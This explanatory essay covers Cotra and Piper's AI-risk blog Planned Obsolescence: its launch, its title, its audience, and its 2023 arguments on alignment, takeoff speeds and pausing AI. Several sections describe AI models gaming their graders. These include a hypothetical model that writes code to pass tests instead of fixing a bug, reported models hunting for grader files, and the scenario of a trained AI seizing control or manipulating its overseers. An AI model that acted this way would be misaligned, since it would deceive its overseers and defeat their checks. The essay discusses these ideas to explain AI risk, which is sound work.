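# Planned Obsolescence: how Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's blog on AI began and what it set out to do

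## The authors, their jobs and the launch in March 2023

Planned Obsolescence is a blog about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper launched it on 27 March 2023. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and Piper was a journalist at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. They wrote most of the early posts for a general audience. The blog has since moved to Substack.

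Cotra and Piper described their subject as "AI futurism and AI alignment". In the early posts, alignment means making an AI system try to do what its designers intend. An aligned system can still be bad for the world, because its designers may intend bad things. Cotra devoted one of the first posts to this distinction, and Open Philanthropy highlighted that post when it compiled its staff's writings on AI in October 2024.

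AI futurism is the looser term, and Cotra and Piper did not define it in their announcement. Judging by their later posts, it means reasoning about what more capable AI may do to society, the economy and research, for example whether it could speed up economic growth or do the work of the people who now build it.

### Cotra at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has since changed its name, gave out about $350 million in 2021, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The foundation had been making grants to reduce the risks of advanced AI since about 2016. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Cotra in late March 2023, just as the blog was starting.

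Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. She already had that title in early 2021, when she took questions on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Back then she divided her work between AI and cause prioritisation, which means deciding which problems a funder should take on. By 2023, she told Wiblin, her work had been "all AI all the time" for about three years. She had mostly done research and written articles, but she was now moving towards grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, which meant working out which technical alignment projects it should fund and where the field had gaps.

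Ajeya described her work in the months before the launch in an undated EA Forum comment, evidently from around the spring of 2023. She said she had recently taken on much of the foundation's technical AI safety grantmaking. In November and December she had worked full-time on proposals from grantees who had lost funding in the crash of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field. That work tailed off in January, and she turned to a few bigger grants, some thinking about how to approach the next ones, and "some writing projects". She didn't say whether the blog was one of them.

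By then Cotra was known for two long reports. In the first, *Draft report on AI timelines*, which she posted on the forum LessWrong in 2020, she asked when someone would be able to train "transformative" AI, powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. She estimated how much computation the training would take, partly by comparison with the human brain (hence the report's usual name, "biological anchors"), and then when a company or a government could afford that much. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she restated her original estimate as roughly a 15 percent chance by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by about 2050. In his introduction to the 2023 interview, Wiblin put her estimate at 50 percent by 2036, much higher than her own figure.

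Cotra's dates turned out to be too late, and by 2022 she had already moved her even-odds date up to about 2040. Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) and found that she had come close on how fast spending would grow and computation would get cheaper. Almost all of the error came from another input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Her assumption amounted to a gain of about 30 percent a year, but the true figure was nearer 200 percent. Cotra had warned in the report that she had given this input the least time.

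In the second report, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra asked what would happen if AI companies raced to build the most powerful systems they could, used the most straightforward training method she could think of, and took only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. The method trains a large neural network on a wide variety of hard tasks and rewards it according to human ratings and other measures of performance. She concluded that under these assumptions misaligned AI would more likely than not take control from humanity.

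That conclusion depends on three assumptions. Cotra found it plausible that the training method would scale far enough. She adopted the other two, the racing and the thin precautions, as a starting point for discussion and said that she did not necessarily believe them. She made her argument using an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Training makes Alex a capable planner that understands a good deal about its own situation, including that humans are grading it and what mistakes they tend to make, which Cotra called "situational awareness". Alex can then earn the highest reward by looking safe at all times and exploiting the graders' errors where it can, which she called "playing the training game". While people keep a close watch, the harm stays limited. Once many copies of Alex are at work in the world and people can no longer follow what they do, seizing control serves almost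 any goal Alex might have better than continued obedience does. Both phrases became titles of launch posts on the blog.

She also had some practice at making technical work readable. She co-wrote a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. On the EA Forum, she said her part was mainly to make the report accessible to a broader audience by making sure it answered her own "dumb questions". She logged about 100 hours on this. She called herself "semi-technical". She had studied computer science and could write simple programs, but her daily work was mostly writing.

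### Piper at Future Perfect

Piper had written for Vox's Future Perfect section since 2018. According to MDWiki's *Kelsey Piper*, a copy of her Wikipedia article, the section covers major issues, including pandemics, climate change and AI risk, from the standpoint of effective altruism. Before Vox she headed the writing team at Triplebyte, a technology recruiting company. An undated profile by the Improve the News Foundation gives her title at Vox as senior staff writer and adds that she studied symbolic systems at Stanford, where she founded the effective altruism student group.

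Piper contributed explanatory journalism. Her main concern as a writer was global catastrophic risks, which could kill or ruin a large part of humanity, and she saw journalism as a way to make them widely known and help get something done about them. Many reporters would be reluctant to describe their job that way. By 2023 she had spent about five years writing on subjects like this for people with no background in them, while Cotra's best-known work had mainly reached readers who already followed the debate.

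### The launch

The public mood had changed since Cotra's first report. In 2019 and 2020, she told Wiblin, thoughtful reviewers wanted to know whether it was even plausible that AI could transform the world within a couple of decades. By March 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just out, journalists were asking her whether a model's score of 95 on an IQ test meant that the end of the world was a couple of years away. She explained that the model had seen far more IQ tests than any human, and that people also get better at them with practice. Her own forecasts had become shorter too, but her views had shifted less than those of the people she was talking to.

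Cotra and Piper announced the blog in a brief post on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued about AI risk for many years. Cotra's list of posts on LessWrong dates the announcement to 27 March 2023. On the EA Forum, they introduced themselves as Kelsey and Ajeya and said they had both thought a fair bit about the biggest technical and political challenges in making AI go well. Much of that thinking was either unwritten or contained in long technical reports, and the blog was an attempt to make it more accessible.

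The blog launched with seven posts. *What we're doing here* opened the series. *Situational awareness* and *Playing the training game* covered the two ideas from Cotra's takeover report, and *Training AIs to help us align AIs* discussed one possible remedy. *The ethics of AI red-teaming* was about deliberately provoking an AI system into bad behaviour in order to study it. The other two were *Alignment researchers disagree a lot* and the post on terminology, *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*.

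The blog looks like a small operation. Cotra and Piper thanked one person, under the username ilzolende, for formatting the posts, and they invited questions and comments at a shared email address on the blog's domain. The site ran on Ghost, a blogging program. Ghost's public directory lists Cotra as the blog's creator and does not list Piper as a contributor. But the posts shown in that entry run to November 2024, so it is weak evidence of who did what at the start.

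Each post also had an audio version in a synthetic copy of its author's voice, which Cotra and Piper made from recordings using Descript Overdub. On the podcast feed, *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, they asked listeners to "excuse any stiltedness" because the voice was still learning. The first episode is the blog's opening post, published under Cotra's name. At least one reader missed the feed and suggested on the EA Forum that Cotra and Piper start a podcast, and Cotra replied with the link.

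Other forum readers were welcoming. One called the pair among the very best communicators on alignment. Another wanted them to cross-post every piece to the forum, so as not to have to check one more outside blog. The reply was that Cotra and Piper expected to post too often for that, but would reconsider if enough people asked.

### The blog and the day jobs

The blog's subject matter overlapped almost completely with the two jobs. Cotra was deciding which alignment research to fund, and AI risk was part of Piper's beat. The remark about long technical reports fits Cotra's work especially well. The draft of her timelines report ran to over 200 pages with appendices, according to Epoch AI, a research group that published a guide to it. She had also told Wiblin that alongside her grantmaking she hoped to "write quite a bit" about what she was funding and why, though she didn't mention the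 blog in that answer.

The formal relation of *Planned Obsolescence* to Open Philanthropy and Vox is harder to establish. In the blog's short description, Cotra and Piper named themselves as the main writers and left room for guest posts. They did not name their employers there, in the forum announcement or in the podcast description. Nor did they state in any of the three whether the blog represented either employer, whether they wrote it in working hours, or who, if anyone, paid for it.

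Statements of this kind were fairly common around Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive at the time, stated his role on the *About* page of his blog, Cold Takes, in 2021 and added that "all opinions are my own". Cotra had made similar statements. She marked an EA Forum comment on an unrelated matter as "speaking for myself", and when she released the draft timelines report she asked people not to share it widely, partly because its conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". The lack of such a line in the blog's launch material is not evidence either way, because some people leave it out when the answer seems obvious to them.

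Open Philanthropy later addressed the question of opinions in its October 2024 list of staff writings, which includes Planned Obsolescence. In the introduction to the list, the foundation says that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree. This disclaimer covers Cotra's posts well enough, though it came nineteen months after the launch and does not address the questions of working time and money.

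The nearest equivalent for Piper is the ethics statement on her Vox author page, as it stood in 2024. In it, Vox says that foundations and individual donors pay for part of Future Perfect and that it makes editorial decisions separately from fundraising. Vox also promises to disclose, when relevant, a writer's personal donations to an organisation that appears in a story. The statement does not name the donors, and it concerns Future Perfect's own coverage, so it does not apply to a blog that a Vox writer runs elsewhere.

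Cotra had a say in which researchers got grants, and Piper might well have had reason to write about or quote the same researchers. A reader could fairly want to know how the two handled that, but they did not discuss it in the announcement, the blog's self-description or the podcast notes. Wiblin, for comparison, told his listeners at the start of the March 2023 interview that Cotra's employer was the largest donor to his organisation.

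Piper soon used the blog to say what she wanted to happen. In *Is it time for a pause?* (Piper, 2023), she responded to an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. She had doubts about the letter and preferred mandatory outside audits, but she wrote that if the decision were hers, she would start slowing AI development at once and slow it further later. She cited her conversations with people in Silicon Valley and policymakers in Washington as evidence that opinion was moving her way. She did not mention Vox in the post or say whether she had held those conversations as a reporter.

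## What the title means and whom the blog was for

Piper's post about the pause also uses the word in the blog's title plainly. Piper wrote that the most important thing was to pause when the next model would be "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely". The word usually describes things like fax machines, but Piper applied it to people. The blog uses "obsolescence" to mean that AI does the important work and makes the important decisions, and nobody needs humans for either any more.

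### The future in the opening post

In *What we're doing here*, the blog's opening post, Cotra set out to reason in advance about a possible future where AI would be "making all the most important decisions". Her one-line summary concerns decisions rather than work, and machines have taken over a great deal of work while deciding little. A farmer with a combine harvester still chooses what to plant. If AI wrote every letter and every line of code at a company, the company would not yet fit Cotra's summary if its directors still chose what to make, but it arguably would if they signed whatever the AI recommended.

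In the site's tagline on Ghost, Cotra and Piper described the blog more bluntly, as "Thinking ahead to a future where AI decides everything". The tagline drops the word "possible" and replaces "all the most important decisions" with "everything". Taglines have to be short, so the difference isn't evidence that their view changed. Still, someone who saw only the tagline could take it for a forecast, and some critics object to talking about AI that way. For example, in the glossary to its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch tells readers not to treat superintelligence as inevitable.

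Both lines leave open whether such a future would be good or bad. In the launch announcement, Cotra and Piper wrote of challenges "in technical work and in policy to make AI go well", so they evidently thought the outcome was still open and depended on both kinds of work. The lines also don't depend on a revolt by the machines. Cotra's 2022 takeover report had described AI systems that seize control, but people could also willingly hand over decisions one at a time and end up just as obsolete.

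### What is "planned" about it

The term "planned obsolescence" is usually a complaint about products. Malinauskaite and Erdem's *Planned Obsolescence in the Context of a Holistic Legal Sphere* describes businesses that design products with a short lifespan and encourage customers to replace them sooner than they otherwise might.

The idea of planned obsolescence began as a proposal meant to help everybody. In 1932 Bernard London published a pamphlet called *Ending the Depression Through Planned Obsolescence*. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Law and Policy of Product Obsolescence* (2021), he wanted the state to regulate the lifetime of products, so that goods would have to fail after a certain time and people would keep buying new ones. In the modern sense of the term, manufacturers do the planning instead of the government.

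Euroconsumers' *Software obsolescence as a business model?* (2025) describes a newer kind of planned obsolescence. A device still works physically, but the company stops updating its software or withdraws compatibility, and the device becomes vulnerable to attack. This is closer to the blog's subject than a washing machine with a weak part, because a person whom AI has made obsolete still does her job as well as she did last year, and only the world around her has changed.

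The comparison with products is imperfect. When a phone maker retires a phone, it hopes to sell the next one to the same customer. In the blog's version, people are the makers and customers of AI, and also the old model it would replace.

Cotra and Piper did not explain the pun in the announcement or in the blog's short description, where they referred readers to the first post for more detail on what they were about. One could take the planners to be the AI companies, which set out to build systems that can do what people do. Piper's own wording does not quite fit this reading. She wrote that many of the builders thought they would "stumble on" a world-changing system within three to five years, which suggests chance rather than planning.

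The title could also be a call to plan, since humanity may be heading for obsolescence and had better work out beforehand how that should go. This reading is better supported, because both the summary and the tagline are about thinking ahead. It also fits Piper's argument for slowing down. She thought the builders were reasonably likely to be wrong about a timeline of three or five years, but she began to suspect they were right when the timeline was fifteen or twenty. That would leave some time to plan, though not a lot. All of this is inference, and a pun can carry both meanings.

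### When people would count as obsolete

"Obsolete" is a vague word, and it matters how one measures it. Three years after the launch, Cotra (2026) proposed a fairly exact test in *Six milestones for AI automation*. The test is how far output would fall in some part of the economy if all the humans were removed from it.

Without farmers, food production would fall by 100 percent. Ploughs and combine harvesters don't run themselves, so everyone would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000. Cotra guesses that removing the machines and keeping the farmers would shrink the harvest by well over 90 percent. The two losses don't have to add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Impressive machinery is therefore weak evidence that people are obsolete, since a sector can depend almost completely on its machines and still produce nothing without people.

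Cotra marks three points on this scale. The first is adequacy, when machines can produce something by themselves, however slowly and badly, so removing humans would no longer cut output by 100 percent. The second is parity, when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people would. The third is supremacy, when removing the people would increase output. She applies each point to AI research and to AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power plants behind it, for six milestones in total.

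Obsolescence most naturally corresponds to supremacy. At parity, people would probably still be better than AI at many important subtasks, so a sensible company would keep them. Cotra's definition of "full automation" of AI research and development also falls some way short of obsolescence. Under that definition, the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent, a threshold she admits is arbitrary. A company that stood to lose a fifth of its speed would have a good reason not to fire anyone.

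Her example of supremacy is chess. A computer playing alone would now easily beat a team of a human and a computer, unless the human defers to the computer on every move, in which case the team can get a draw. A human who always defers has no influence on the game, even with the final say. This connects the two parts of the blog's idea, because someone who contributes nothing to the work also has no decisions left to make, whatever the team's rules are.

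But people still play chess, and other people still watch them. Cotra says herself that her comparison holds for someone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar, and people often have other goals. Parents are not trying to raise children at the lowest cost per child, and a defendant may want a human jury even if a machine would reach better verdicts. We can use her test to judge when an employer would stop paying people for what they produce, but not whether anyone would still want a person involved.

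*Planned Obsolescence* and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, both take up the question of why people in charge would ever agree to defer to AI on every decision. The paper describes a cycle that requires no ill will from anybody. People first use AI for emails and office administration. Once AI sets the pace of business, competitors need more of it to keep up, and as the economy grows more complex, people entrust more of the critical decisions to it. Eventually, switching the systems off becomes as impractical as switching off the power grid. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that has it.

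Suppose a freight company lets an AI system set its prices and routes from minute to minute. A rival whose managers set prices at a Monday meeting will lose business until it does the same. Its managers can keep their titles, but they will mostly lose money when they overrule the system, so they will eventually stop. This argument about incentives assumes that the AI's judgement is better nearly all the time and that neither customers nor the law requires a human decision. Either assumption could be wrong.

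Something like deference to AI can begin well before anyone loses a job. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes an engineer who has come to dread hearing "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" around the office. When a problem has stumped his team for a few minutes, he gives it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and gets back an impressive solution a few minutes later. He doesn't mind having the solution, but it bothers him that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority and that he feels interchangeable or even obsolete. He may not be obsolete by Cotra's test, since his feelings don't show what his team would produce without its engineers. But he has lost some of his say in decisions, even though he still has his job.

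People can also make the opposite mistake and think humans are obsolete because AI has become so useful. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that in November 2026 AI was making Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive. She compared it to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is an estimate of what the company would lose without its AI. How much it would lose without its researchers is a separate question. In April, Cotra had thought that progress without them would probably grind to a halt within weeks, though she was far from sure.

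### The readers Cotra and Piper had in mind

Cotra and Piper wrote on the EA Forum that the blog was an effort "to make our thinking more accessible". They were "mostly aiming at a broader audience than LessWrong and the EA Forum", but said some forum readers might still find some of the posts interesting.

An article can be popular without being accessible. When Rob Wiblin introduced Cotra to listeners of 80,000 Hours, he mentioned several "widely read" articles of hers, including the takeover report. Someone who already cared about the subject would work through that report, despite its fourteen-word title. The matching blog post has a two-word title, *Situational awareness*.

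People who already care tend to gather on the two forums. LessWrong grew up around essays on how to reason well, and its discussions of AI risk can be very hard for newcomers to join. One LessWrong post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, complains that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had "bad AI timelines and bad ASI ruin conditional probabilities", and that these beliefs controlled funding. To follow this, readers have to know that timelines are estimates of when powerful AI will arrive, that ASI is artificial superintelligence, and that the conditional probability is the chance of disaster if somebody builds it. The post then uses Cotra's timelines report as an example, assuming readers know roughly what it is.

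EA Forum readers share much of that vocabulary, along with some moral assumptions. AlgorithmWatch's glossary describes these assumptions in an unfriendly but useful way. It says effective altruists rely on impartial calculation and "a narrow view of human reason". It defines longtermism, which many effective altruists take seriously, as the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, so that the chance of human extinction counts for more than, say, building a hospital today. Many people on the forum would dispute the wording, and not all of them are longtermists. But a writer there can say that a risk matters because of future generations and expect most readers to know the argument, while an outsider may well wonder why the hospital matters less.

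The announcement shows a small trace of this familiarity. Cotra used only first names on the EA Forum, but wrote "Kelsey Piper and I" in the LessWrong version, *new blog planned obsolescence*.

The broader audience is less clear, because Cotra and Piper defined it only by contrast. They didn't name a profession or say how much a reader should already know. Policy staff, machine-learning engineers, the journalists who were calling Cotra about IQ tests, or anyone who read Piper in Vox would fit the description.

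The titles of the launch posts suggest readers between newcomers and specialists. *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* corrects a mistake that only someone who has already met the word "aligned" could make. *Alignment researchers disagree a lot* will interest people who know that alignment researchers exist and had perhaps assumed they agree. A complete newcomer could surely have followed both posts, but wouldn't have looked for them. The blog was probably most useful to people who had begun to hear about AI risk in early 2023 and wanted to know what the specialists meant.

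When Cotra and Piper said they were not planning to cross-post everything to the forum, one commenter proposed a monthly forum post with links to the new pieces. The commenter argued that the blog would have fewer readers if it never appeared on the forum, and that forum readers would probably get something out of it. Another suggested posting the most substantial pieces in full and putting the rest in the forum's section for short notes. By 6 April the forum's staff had cross-posted Piper's piece on the pause, with her permission and a note warning that she might not see or answer the comments.

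## How the 2023 posts explained AI progress and risk

The blog's 2023 posts are short. Cotra and Piper put 14 of them on the podcast feed, where the readings run from 2 minutes 21 seconds to 9 minutes 24 seconds and average about five and a half minutes. The seven launch posts take 35 minutes in all. One LessWrong reader commented under *new blog planned obsolescence* that they had "slurped them all down in one sitting".

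A short post can be hard to follow if it uses terms or assumes background that a newcomer doesn't know. It may also be easy to follow only because the author left the difficult part to another post.

### Looking good to the grader

Cotra's *Situational awareness* and *Playing the training game*, which together run for about 15 minutes in audio, make a single argument using the two ideas from her takeover report. In Cotra and Piper's summary on the feed, an AI system earns more reward if it understands precisely how people will evaluate it, so training encourages it to look good even when that means disregarding what people intended.

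Reward here means the score that a training program uses to adjust a model. Training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The scores come from human raters or automatic checks, and both make mistakes. A model that tries to do what its designers intend will score well most of the time, but it will lose points wherever the raters are wrong. A model that understands the raters can gain those points too. Because training uses only the score, not the motive behind it, it favours the second model.

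Suppose a company trains a model to fix bugs and scores each repair by running ten tests. If a bug is very hard to fix, a model that knows about the tests can write code that produces the ten expected answers and fails on everything else. That code gets full marks, while a model that admits it couldn't find the bug gets none.

Outside the blog, Cotra compared humanity to an orphaned eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company. The child has to hire an adult to run it based on a work trial the child designs, without résumés or references. A candidate who wants to loot the company will do as well in the trial as an honest one, and perhaps better.

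Cotra's more technical definition of situational awareness is much harder to follow. The forum entry *Situational Awareness* quotes it as "a cluster of skills", which include a system's ability to predict its own behaviour, understand the forces that shaped it, and know which other actors may have power over it. The entry also defines the term in machine-learning language, as "a strong form of out-of-context meta-learning". Cotra and Piper kept only the part about evaluation in the blog's one-line summary. This leaves out some of what matters for a takeover, but a newcomer can follow it without knowing any machine learning.

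Cotra expected models to gain situational awareness gradually, one skill after another, though the plain version can also make it sound like something a model either has or lacks. In a talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, she compared it to arithmetic. Small language models had memorised particular sums that came up often in their training data, while bigger ones seemed to be doing something closer to calculation, if imperfectly.

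In the LessWrong discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, someone asked why models don't cheat all the time if training rewards gaming. One participant replied that models do cheat on their scores fairly regularly in everyday coding, and that nobody had claimed they always do. That seems right. Cotra's argument is that training encourages gaming, but it doesn't establish how strongly. On most tasks, doing the job properly is still the easiest way to look good, and fixing faulty tests weakens the incentive to cheat further.

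In *Training AIs to help us align AIs*, Cotra also argues that people could get a lot of useful alignment work out of a model that plays the training game, provided they can accurately recognise good work. This condition is hard to meet, because the problem began with graders who make mistakes.

In 2023 this was largely a prediction. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models now search for files with names like "grader.py" during tests, and that awareness of being tested had risen from 1–2 percent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models. OpenAI has since acknowledged that this awareness has affected the results of alignment evaluations.

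### What perfect alignment leaves unsolved

In *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, Cotra argued that AI could still be bad for the world even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that AI systems never wanted to disregard their designers' intent.

Cotra gave the example of Google, which could use perfect alignment techniques to train very smart models that were fully motivated to do whatever it asked. If asked, the models would work as hard at selling customers' private information, or censoring YouTube videos that criticise the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, as they would at raising Google's advertising revenue. Whether the outcome was good would depend on what Google wanted, which no training technique determines. Cotra also counted inequality, high-stakes errors and disputes over the chain of command among the problems that would remain.

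This post is easy to follow because Cotra defines the one word that matters and readers will know Google. Her list of orders includes "optimize TPU load balancing", which means sharing out work among Google's AI chips. The phrase will puzzle most people outside the industry, but they can follow the argument without it.

A reader made a strong objection in a comment under *new blog planned obsolescence*. The reader agreed that "aligned" shouldn't mean "good", but doubted that the two are as separate as Cotra suggests. In the reader's example, if Google told a very powerful AI to increase advertising revenue, the AI might cover the earth in computers running bots that click on ads. Google could add that the AI mustn't kill anyone and that the chief executive must stay in control and be happy with the result, but the AI might then manipulate the chief executive's mind. Almost any large plan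 would also cause slightly more or fewer deaths somewhere, so the AI would need some idea of how many are too many. The reader argued that an AI that handled all this as Google would wish must understand so much about goodness that making it good would be only a small further step.

Another commenter replied that Google never wanted the earth covered in computers, so an AI that did this wouldn't be aligned. An aligned AI acts on its best guess about what people meant. Current models already infer that someone who asks for coffee doesn't want them to steal it. An ordinary person understands goodness well enough to do science without causing a catastrophe, though few people would want one to run the world.

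A third contribution was less optimistic about ordinary people, arguing that those who feel most righteous often show no doubt, and that a model trained to "act morally" might mistake any attempt to correct it for a trick.

The objection doesn't undermine Cotra's main claim, because understanding what is good is different from acting on it. A perfectly aligned model at Google could know exactly why selling private information is wrong and sell it anyway because Google asked. The objection is a reasonable point about difficulty, since getting an AI to grasp what its designers really mean may well require most of what it would take to get it to grasp what is good.

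### How a lab could multiply its workforce by 100,000

In Cotra's imaginary Google, people still give the orders and presumably still build the models. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, by Tom Davidson, is about what happens when a lab no longer needs people to build them. Davidson had developed a model of how fast AI might improve.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses Mount Everest to illustrate how AI progress could be fast without sudden jumps. Each point on the mountain's face is about as high as the points a millimetre away, but the face is still too steep to ski down safely. Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

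In the blog post, Davidson argued that once a lab trains AI that can fully replace its employees, it can multiply its workforce by 100,000. If the copies of the AI worked on AI research, they could develop AI far beyond human level in under a year.

The number is so large because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and the same chips can run copies once training ends. In a footnote to a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Piper gives Davidson's estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-6, then hypothetical, could run tens of millions of tasks in parallel. Tens of millions divided by 100,000 is a few hundred, so the claim assumes a lab with hundreds of staff.

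A rough calculation with illustrative inputs, not Davidson's own, reproduces the order of magnitude. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes roughly three times as much computation in training as in ordinary use. Suppose a lab trains a model on 200 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips could then run the model at about 70 million tokens a second. A person thinks at about 8 tokens a second, going by the figures in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), so the chips could run more than 8 million copies at human speed. Working 24 hours a day instead of 8, the copies would equal about 25 million people, or 100,000 times the workforce of a lab with 250 employees. The model's size doesn't affect the result, because a bigger model takes proportionally more computation both to train and to run.

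Epoch AI did a similar calculation with real data in October 2025, when OpenAI was generating an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day. At a human pace of 240,000 tokens per working day, this would be the output of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needs between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, and on that basis the same output is equivalent to the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The central estimate is about 700 times the total staff of the frontier labs, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000.

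This is well short of 100,000, but it doesn't refute Davidson, who was writing about a larger training run at some later date. The multiple also depends heavily on the lab's headcount, since growing from 250 people to 2,500 would cut it by a factor of ten without any change in the technology.

A workforce 100,000 times larger would not do research 100,000 times faster, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. If the speed of research grew with the square root of the workforce, the lab would speed up about 316 times and get through a year of progress in a little over a day. But the copies also need chips for their experiments, and these may be the same chips they run on. New ideas may also get harder to find. "Under a year" holds only if these limits don't slow the work too much.

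The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a more basic objection, which he put to Cotra in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He argued that an AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this learning can go only as fast as the organisations do. Cotra asked whether AI might get better at carrying over skills from areas where data is easy to collect. Narayanan's limit seems more convincing for booking travel than for AI research, where the organisation is the lab itself and much of the work happens on its own computers.

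Davidson's premise was that AI can *fully* replace the staff, and as of September 2026 it had not done so at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, and that several teams had stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because AI agents now did much of that work. But people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

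The short format weakens this argument more than the other three. The reading lasts 3 minutes 53 seconds, and a newcomer would need much longer than that to check the "100,000 times" figure, even though they could understand it at once.

In *Language models surprised us* (August 2023), Cotra and Piper pointed out that most experts had underestimated how much language models would improve in 2022 and 2023. They thought more surprises might be coming and called on experts to register predictions for 2024 and 2025 right away. Recording predictions in advance is sensible because people tend to remember having expected whatever happened. A later post, *Scale, schlep, and systems*, attributed the fast progress to larger models and to "schlep", the tedious work of turning them into usable products.

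### The case for delay and its costs

If AI could become vastly superhuman within a year of replacing a lab's researchers, the time to slow down is before it replaces them. Piper had already argued for slowing down in *Is it time for a pause?*, published three days after the launch. She proposed holding off on training much larger language models, rather than slowing all AI research, which is spread across companies, universities, nonprofits and the internet. This would give researchers time to study the models they already had. She thought they could learn a lot in five years, because models had only just become capable enough for useful experiments on topics such as deception.

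Most of her doubts about the proposed six-month pause were practical. Six months would achieve little if the labs then went straight back to work. The pause would also affect almost no one but OpenAI, perhaps the only company able to train anything bigger than GPT-4 in that time. Its rivals could use the six months to catch up, and OpenAI might then respond with an even larger training run than it had planned. (Several companies have passed GPT-4 since, so a similar pause today would affect more of them.) Ideally, she wrote, developers would make models slightly bigger, stop to test them and think, then repeat.

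Matthew Barnett objected to pauses for a different reason, in a thread that a reader summarised under the forum copy of Piper's post. He argued that companies normally can't make their training runs a million times larger quickly, so AI improves in steps small enough for people to test safety methods along the way. During a ban on large runs, chips and algorithms would keep improving. Companies could then make one large jump when the ban ended, and a longer ban would mean a bigger jump. A government could lift the ban gradually, but Barnett thought it risky to count on this, since a war, for example, might push it into dropping the ban overnight.

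Piper did not reply in that discussion. Her plan of small steps is roughly the gradual lifting that Barnett distrusted. But by his reasoning, a six-month pause would cause only a small jump, so his objection applies more strongly to the long slowdown Piper wanted than to the letter she had doubts about.

The pause post is less suitable for newcomers than its plain style suggests, because Piper uses "alignment", "ML models" and "transformative AI" without defining them. Newcomers might not follow it without first reading Cotra's launch posts, which would give them enough background.

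A month later, Piper argued the other side in *The costs of caution*. About 150,000 people die every day, and nearly all of these deaths are in some sense preventable with sufficiently advanced medicine. Five million families a year bury a child under five. Tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and policymakers work on such problems, but many useful questions get no attention because there aren't enough people. Piper drew on Davidson's argument to imagine hundreds of millions of superhuman AI biomedical researchers, more than a thousand times the present effort. She concluded that anyone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of the arrival of AI that can do human research.

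She thought even this estimate might be far too low, because it was based only on AI making talent plentiful. That is a bit like treating electricity only as a way to make torchlight plentiful and ignoring washing machines and aeroplanes. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she believed faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted AI progress to slow down, because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seemed too high.

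One reader of the Planned Obsolescence post wanted her to show that the harm from delay is small compared with the risks, without relying on the value of future generations. About 27 million people die every six months. Suppose, very generously, that a six-month delay in AI would cause all of those deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved would roughly equal the number lost if the delay lowered the chance of everyone dying by a third of a percentage point. That is a small reduction for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent. It is more than the entire risk for someone who puts it at one in a thousand, and someone who agrees with Barnett that pauses make things worse would expect no reduction at all.

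Commenters also doubted the benefits. One pointed out that scientists designed the covid vaccine very quickly, but trials, manufacturing and distribution took most of the time. Another replied that even with a few years of trials, a cure would arrive in 2040 rather than 2200, and that 100 million extra planners could do a lot to improve manufacturing. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* extends the first point, arguing that cells take time to divide, mice take time to breed, and people can take a lifetime to fall ill, however clever the researcher. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* raises the possibility that companies use a false promise of cures to justify a dangerous race. These doubts make "within years" look optimistic. They also mean less would be lost by being cautious, which supports the conclusion Piper had already reached.

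A self-described lay reader pointed out that cures already exist for many of the worst diseases, but poor people go without them because they can't pay, and asked why AI would change that. Piper discusses how fast cures would arrive and how cheap goods would become, but says little about who would get them.

*The costs of caution* is the easiest of these posts to read. It is about 800 words long and uses almost no technical vocabulary, partly because Piper takes her most debatable number from Davidson, whom she calls only "Tom".

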